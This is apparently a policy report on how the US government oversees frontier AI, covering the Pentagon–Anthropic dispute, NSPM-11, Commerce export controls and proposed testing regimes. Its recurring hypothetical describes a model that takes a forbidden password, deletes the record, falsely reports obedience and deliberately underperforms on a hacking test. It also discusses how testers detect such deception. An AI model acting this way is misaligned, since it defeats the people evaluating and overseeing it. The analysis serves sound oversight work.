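The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

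The disagreement was about uses that the law might allow. Suppose an agency buys location records on millions of Americans from a data broker and wants a model to pick out everyone who attended certain protests. The department's wording would permit this unless a law forbade it, and the department's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether one did. Anthropic's wording would forbid it even if it were legal.

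The department had a reasonable case that elected officials and courts, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. But it did not have to buy from Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. It also had alternatives. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

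### Two designations and two courts

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three measures that Hegseth and President Trump took against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military". These measures went well beyond ending a contract. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer emails about its civilian planes.

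The formal designations had a narrower legal basis. Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, which let the department exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
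| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

The San Francisco judge called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

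The appeals court was much more willing to defer to the department. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a conflict, according to MeriTalk. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the 2018 Act. He considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

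The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts applied different laws. One law refers to an adversary, which hardly describes an American company that negotiates openly over a contract, while the other refers more broadly to a "person", which includes such a company. Under the broader wording, almost any supplier with technical control over its product could be a risk. Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

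The court had not announced a rehearing by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant one. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive. No decision appears to have become public by early December, so the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force, while the one under the defence statute did not.

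The surviving designation covers the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. The public can still buy Claude, and contractors can still buy it for work for other customers, though a company that wants one programming tool for all its staff may find it simpler to choose another supplier. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed on behalf of technology companies, cites significant compliance burdens. Anthropic got a hearing before independent judges, but the department's order of 6 March gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude, and that period ended three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

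### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

On 5 June Trump applied part of the department's position to every company that supplies AI to military and intelligence agencies. In his memorandum NSPM-11, he directed the agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also make sure that no company can prevent the system's use.

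The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A supplier could argue that it still allows a clause against mass surveillance, because such a clause lets the company sue for breach of contract but not switch anything off. An official could answer that the clause is a way to "prevent use". A company that updated a model already in service so that it refused certain military requests would have a much weaker argument, because the update would be a material modification. These are interpretations of the text, and the agencies may well settle the matter by demanding more in their contracts.

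Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system in use but not who decides what is lawful. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which he wrote with Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that Congress should set the limits. That is sensible, because a statute could forbid the protest search described above on every supplier's model, whereas Anthropic's clause covers only Anthropic's models.

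As far as the law allows, an agency must end its contracts with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This includes work the company does as a subcontractor. The policies also cover reliability, security and ideological bias, so officials have several possible grounds for ending a contract. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing threat intelligence, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Such an exception could cover the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model, although none appears to be public.

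The agencies also had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. Having several vendors may weaken a supplier's bargaining position more than the threat of termination does. Anthropic could insist on its two limits partly because the military was already using Claude, whereas an agency with four interchangeable models could lose one and use the others instead.

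NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" Biden's NSM-25, so no presidential directive now supports CAISI's role as the main contact for AI developers. The new memorandum requires the Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Nguyen describes this as bringing testing in-house. That is true of the models that military and intelligence agencies use, but NSM-25 also provided for civilian tests of models before their public release, and NSPM-11 includes no replacement for those tests.

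Michael Horowitz, his co-author, found "more continuity than change" in the policies for the agencies themselves, particularly in making commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he doubted that everyone would trust this White House to follow them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, saying the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

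The memorandum covers only systems the government uses. A company could accept its terms for a version on a military network and keep full control of the version it sells to everyone else. Companies have limited means of getting the government's decisions reviewed. NSPM-11 creates no right enforceable in court. A company can dispute the loss of a contract under ordinary procurement law, but the government can end most contracts "for convenience", without showing that the supplier did anything wrong.

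### The Commerce letter of 12 June

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the government took an action that affected every user of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had not been widely released, uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

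Reuters saw a copy, and its report appears in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or letting any foreign national use it, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called this the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

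Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
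- A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials call such a notice an "is-informed" letter, and had used others to restrict sales of chips to China.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

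The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, although the letter was about two existing ones. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The arrangement resembles a settlement with a regulator, except that no regulation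 set out what Anthropic had to do.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Canada asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's computers is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought Commerce lacked this power.

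The government had two decent answers. The first is that a foreign laboratory can distil a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the finished version of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. The second answer is that some replies, such as working code for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds this plausible, but the argument would justify controls on dangerous replies more easily than a ban on every conversation.

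The regulation on military intelligence was an even worse fit, because it concerns particular countries and uses, whereas Lutnick's order covered everyday use by people from countries such as Canada. Rozenshtein thought the export action had a better legal basis than the supply-chain designation, but he wrote before the public could read the letter and see which regulation Lutnick had chosen.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the statute under which people usually sue federal agencies, so a future challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

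Congress had little more success. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice procedures in the 2018 Act, whether other companies' models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the restrictions lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the restrictions 12 days later without publishing criteria for future cases.

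### A civilian department with a national security power

Software companies had welcomed the takeover of encryption licensing in 1996 by the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. In 2026, however, Commerce restricted commercial AI more than the Defense Department had. Lutnick's letter made two models unavailable to everyone, whereas Hegseth's designation had removed Claude only from military work.

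He also had fewer people to persuade. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Commerce can send an is-informed letter without their approval. Nobody therefore had a formal opportunity to object to the restriction, although the same rule had once given defence officials a way to object to exports.

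When asked whether his bureau had analysed the models, Kessler said this was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. His answer weakens one of the companies' reasons for preferring civilian testing, because although CAISI has no interception mission, a developer that gives it a model is giving that model to the department that can block its export. Kessler added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary process in Trump's order.

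The Commerce Department does not always make the decisions it announces. In November its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

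The interim final rule on remote access to GPUs requires licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also formally deleted the export category that Biden had created for the weights of advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Mayer Brown had suggested in June that Commerce publish a technical threshold for models of concern, so that all developers would know whether their models were covered. Without one, Commerce can still tell a developer by private letter, after launch, that its model needs an export licence.

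## Ways to divide AI oversight, tested against the cases

In December 2026, the NSA director judged models' hacking ability under an executive order, and a small Commerce Department centre tested models by agreement with their developers. The Commerce Secretary could force a company to withdraw a model by sending it a letter about exports. Nobody had designed this arrangement as a whole. The alternatives follow four basic designs: an intelligence agency leads, a civilian agency leads with intelligence support, several agencies split the powers by function, or an independent regulator or outside assessors decide.

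The earlier disputes suggest five questions to ask about each design. The table gives short answers.

| Question | Intelligence agency | Civilian agency with intelligence support | Split by function | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the expertise? | Strong on foreign attackers, narrower elsewhere | Broad, but thin on current budgets | Each agency keeps its own | Assessors can hire from industry, but few know secrets |
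| Who sees the results? | Officials with clearances | The public, if officials allow it | Depends on the sharing rules | The regulator, and others the law names |
| Who can appeal? | Nobody, under Executive Order 14409 | Developers, if a statute lets them | Agencies, to the White House | Developers, if a statute lets them |
| Does the tester want to exploit what it finds? | Yes | No, but Commerce also controls exports | Only the NSA does | No, but developers may pay the assessors |
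| How fast can it act? | Quickly | Quickly, with enough staff | Slowly when agencies disagree | Slowly until the assessors are in place |

### A model with two problems

Suppose testers give a new model a practice network containing 50 flaws, and the secret threshold for a "covered" model is finding 30 of them. The model finds 45. It also takes a password from a computer the testers had placed off limits, deletes the record of doing so, and reports that it obeyed all its instructions.

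A test of hacking ability counts the flaws the model finds. The score is 45 whether the model told the truth or lied, so even an excellent test would not detect a lie. The model could also recognise the test and deliberately find only 20 flaws. Its score would then understate its hacking ability and fall below the threshold.

Testers need other methods to detect deception. They can keep records that the model cannot alter and compare them with its own account of what it did. They can give it the same tasks in a setting that looks like ordinary work and see whether it behaves differently. They can also train it briefly on correct answers, because a sudden jump in its score may mean that it had been hiding an ability. People who are good at breaking into computers don't necessarily know how to use these methods.

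### An intelligence agency leads

Executive Order 14409 gives an intelligence agency the lead on one danger, hacking. The National Cyber Director's reported plan for a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence would have gone further.

The NSA would probably understand the score of 45 better than anyone else. Its analysts might know that a foreign army was searching for the same kinds of flaws, and they could warn the military's suppliers immediately. The agency can also move fast, as it reportedly did when it began testing Anthropic's Mythos before the order's testing process existed.

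However, a model that finds flaws in a practice network can also find them in a foreign ministry's computers, and the NSA would want to use it for that. The agency would therefore have a reason to keep the model after the test and not to disclose some of the flaws it found. Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with a probable NSA backdoor, is the most worrying precedent, because the agency supplied it while advising NIST on civilian standards. DES is a partly reassuring one, since the NSA let a cipher that resisted an attack that was then secret become the civilian standard. In both cases, it took years for outsiders to learn whether the NSA's advice had strengthened or weakened the standard.

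The order has no provision for detecting deception. According to press accounts, the unpublished framework keeps the model in an environment with detailed logs. These might reveal the stolen password, but only if someone compared them with the model's report. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI, requires standard test methods. These could include checks for deception, since a commander needs to know whether a system reports honestly, but they would apply to models the government uses, which may not include this one.

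A developer that disagreed with the result would have nowhere to take its complaint, and it could not check the secret threshold for itself.

### A civilian agency leads with intelligence support

CAISI's May 2026 agreements followed this design. The Commerce centre ran the tests, and specialists from the NSA and other agencies contributed expertise. H.R. 9363 would put the centre into law by requiring the Commerce Secretary to establish it at NIST within 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026).

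*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
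| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

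The SAFE draft is the clearest example of civilian leadership. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release, so they might catch the stolen password while engineers were still experimenting with the model. The centre could also require a company to keep a specified level of human oversight and to limit how fast its models' abilities grew. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

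Britain already has a civilian tester, the AI Security Institute, but it lacks these powers. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and with defence scientists, so its testers can get secret knowledge even though an intelligence agency does not run the institute. It is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release, so developers have little to appeal against.

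The institute also studies deception directly. In an exercise published in December 2025, its researchers and their collaborators had one team train some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a model on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. So even if a civilian tester is the right body to look for the example's second problem, it may fail to find it.

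American experience suggests that a civilian agency needs money as much as legal authority. The Computer Security Act of 1987 let NIST reject the NSA's advice, but NIST had too few cryptographers to do so with confidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed requirement for tests before release, which would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If each evaluator cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the Commerce Department's CAISI could employ 40 on its budget of $10 million a year, with nothing left for computers. That is fewer than seven evaluators for each of the six companies that signed the White House's September accord.

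Putting oversight in a civilian agency does not guarantee openness either, as the halt to the Commerce centre's reports showed. Commerce is also not neutral, since it both promotes American industry and restricts exports. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a release based on evidence from evaluators working in the company's own offices. Regulators normally have such power, but engineers may speak less freely to those evaluators than to a voluntary tester with no power over the product.

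### Agencies split the powers by function

Splitting the powers would prevent any one body from writing a test, applying it and acting on the result. The NSA could write the hacking tasks, the Commerce centre could run them and look for deception, and a separate official could decide whether to delay a model's release. This would answer the Federation of American Scientists' criticism that the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold for covered models.

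The October letter from Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds proposed part of this. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, also published six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that she wants "constant oversight" of frontier models by both the government and independent experts.

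Executive Order 14409 already divides the defence of government computers along these lines. CISA is to issue directives for civilian systems, while the Defense Department and the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) handle their own, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). This works fairly well because each computer belongs to a particular agency. An unreleased AI model does not yet have separate civilian and national security users, so the agencies would all be examining the same model.

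Suppose the model in the example deliberately finds only 20 flaws. The NSA reports a score that makes the model look harmless, and another agency reports that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Only someone who reads both reports will realise that the score is worthless. The 30 days that Biden's 2024 memorandum allowed for sharing results would use up the whole period of government access under Trump's order. Agencies would have to share results within a day or two, and the check for deception should come before anyone relies on the hacking score.

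Agencies also need a rule for disagreements. The 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA halted any disputed action, which favoured the NSA. A new agreement might let a release go ahead if the agencies had not agreed after ten days, which would favour the developer, or stop it until they agreed, which would favour whichever agency was most worried. Congress could choose between these rules. If it left the choice to the agencies, they would probably reach another bargain that few outsiders understood.

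The 2010 staff exchange between Homeland Security and the Defense Department is a better model for sharing expertise, but it would not settle a dispute over a release, because only one decision can stand.

### An independent regulator or outside assessors decide

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department but leave testing to independent organisations. The detailed July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan later revised, shows how such a system could work.

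1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes minimum rules for how developers must manage catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as an attack by a model that escapes control.
2. Organisations apply to the Under Secretary for a licence to assess developers. They must describe their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry.
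3. A licensed organisation assesses the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. It examines their rules, management and monitoring as well as how well they reduce the risks they detect.
4. If a model that the organisation verified turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, it loses its licence, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

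The rule on losing a licence is clever because assessors protect themselves by reporting bad news. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, is quoted in Capitol Releases as wanting "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because he thinks no law can keep up with the technology. But if developers can choose their assessor, they will be tempted to choose the most lenient, and a bad assessor might collect fees for several years before a disaster exposes it.

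The July text deals with deception more directly than Executive Order 14409 does. Its "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A hacking test is not designed to provoke deception, so the definition could cover the model in the example if it lied to the company's own testers. It might not cover lies told only to a government tester or a licensed assessor, because it mentions only the developer. Adding "or any authorised evaluator" would close this gap.

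Another weakness is the definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, dangerous models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to address a different gap by adding language on keeping models contained (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

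The regulator in the July text would not be very independent of the administration. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that one line among the definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. That line has the Commerce Secretary fill the post and provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that developers would at least get advance notice of the rules and a chance to comment. Neither the Commerce letter of June 2026 nor the NSA's threshold gave them that. State attorneys general could also ask to receive certain reports, so a federal official could not easily keep them all secret.

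A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a separate, Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would not promote exports or intercept messages, but the president could still fire its secretary. It would also be the slowest of these proposals to start, because it would have to hire from the same small group of experts as everyone else.

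The Federation of American Scientists' plan to use federally funded research centres as assessors is more modest, and could begin without a new statute. It copies FedRAMP, the programme that uses outside assessors to approve cloud services for government use. Besides MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the federation suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. It accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but thinks both are manageable because these centres already work for the Defense Department.

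An outside assessor might well ask why a model that writes excellent code had found only 20 flaws. But the federation's plan concerns the hacking tests, so someone would have to give the centres the separate job of looking for deception.

Companies have also agreed to hire auditors themselves. In September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for standards on controlling models and for reviews by company boards.

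This is much faster than any of the bills, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". An auditor hired by the company could check for both problems in the example if its contract required it, but the company could reject the auditor's advice. Private testing can also be slow, as the long wait for Windows NT 4.0's security rating showed.

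It is not obvious that the government should leave testing to private organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that government tests could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. Schiff may have meant something closer to government testing in September, when he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill relies on outside organisations, whereas the SAFE draft would place federal employees inside the companies.

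### The best case for the NSA and for a civilian agency

The NSA's best argument is that an AI system's score on a hacking test means little without knowledge of the opponent, and the agency has that knowledge but often cannot share it. Civilian testers might lack this context, as the users of Homeland Security's threat-sharing service did. Testers with security clearances would have more of it, but they would still see only what the intelligence agencies chose to show them.

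Supporters can also argue that the NSA will influence the tests no matter who formally runs them, as it influenced DES and the Digital Signature Standard. An NSA director with formal responsibility would at least have to answer to Congress for the result. This argument would be more persuasive if the administration published the rules the director is supposed to follow.

The best argument for civilian leadership is that the NSA loses less under it than everyone else loses under NSA leadership. NSA specialists can still take part in tests run by Commerce, read the results and warn the military, whereas most civilian experts cannot see tests run by the NSA, and researchers outside the government cannot correct them. Outsiders found the flaw in the Clipper chip's escrow system and the possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG because they could examine the designs. The NSA may be just as good at finding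 such mistakes, but it does not always want to disclose them.

A civilian agency can also examine the whole model, whereas an agency legally assigned to measure a model's hacking ability will pay less attention to whether it lies. For general testing, these arguments are stronger than the NSA's, but they don't show that a civilian agency should judge how urgent a foreign threat is.

### Limits of the historical analogy

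The 1987 Act set rules for how federal agencies protected computers owned by the government or operated on its behalf. A law on frontier models would govern when private companies may use or sell their own products. Congress could pass such a law under its power to regulate commerce, but companies could raise objections that no federal agency could. They might argue, for example, that requiring a licence to publish a model restricts speech, as two professors argued about encryption code. The 1987 settlement is therefore better evidence about how to divide power within the government than about how much power the government should have over developers.

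The balance of expertise has also changed. In the 1980s the NSA knew far more about cryptography than NIST or almost any company. AI developers now employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and they own the models and the computers that run them. The NSA still knows more about foreign attackers, but in understanding how a model works it is closer to where NIST was in the 1980s, and it has to rely on what the developer provides.

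The government could therefore become too dependent on the companies it is supposed to check, though the earlier cases provide little evidence about this danger. Developers also influence the rules directly. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Developers' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but not to let them write the test.

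Models also change much faster than earlier technology. DES served as a federal standard for more than 25 years, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. It can also change a model's abilities in an afternoon by connecting it to new tools. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time. Congress can reasonably put the tester's powers and the right of appeal in a statute, since these should not need to change with every model, but it would be unwise to set a technical threshold that officials cannot both raise and lower.

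Finally, testing an AI model can be less reliable than testing a cipher, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. DES encrypted a message the same way for a bank clerk and an NSA analyst, so a careful test of one copy was good evidence about all the others. With AI models, even Britain's specialists could not reliably tell when the models were hiding their abilities. Moving the tests to another agency would not solve that problem, although an agency that published its methods would give other researchers a better chance of solving it.
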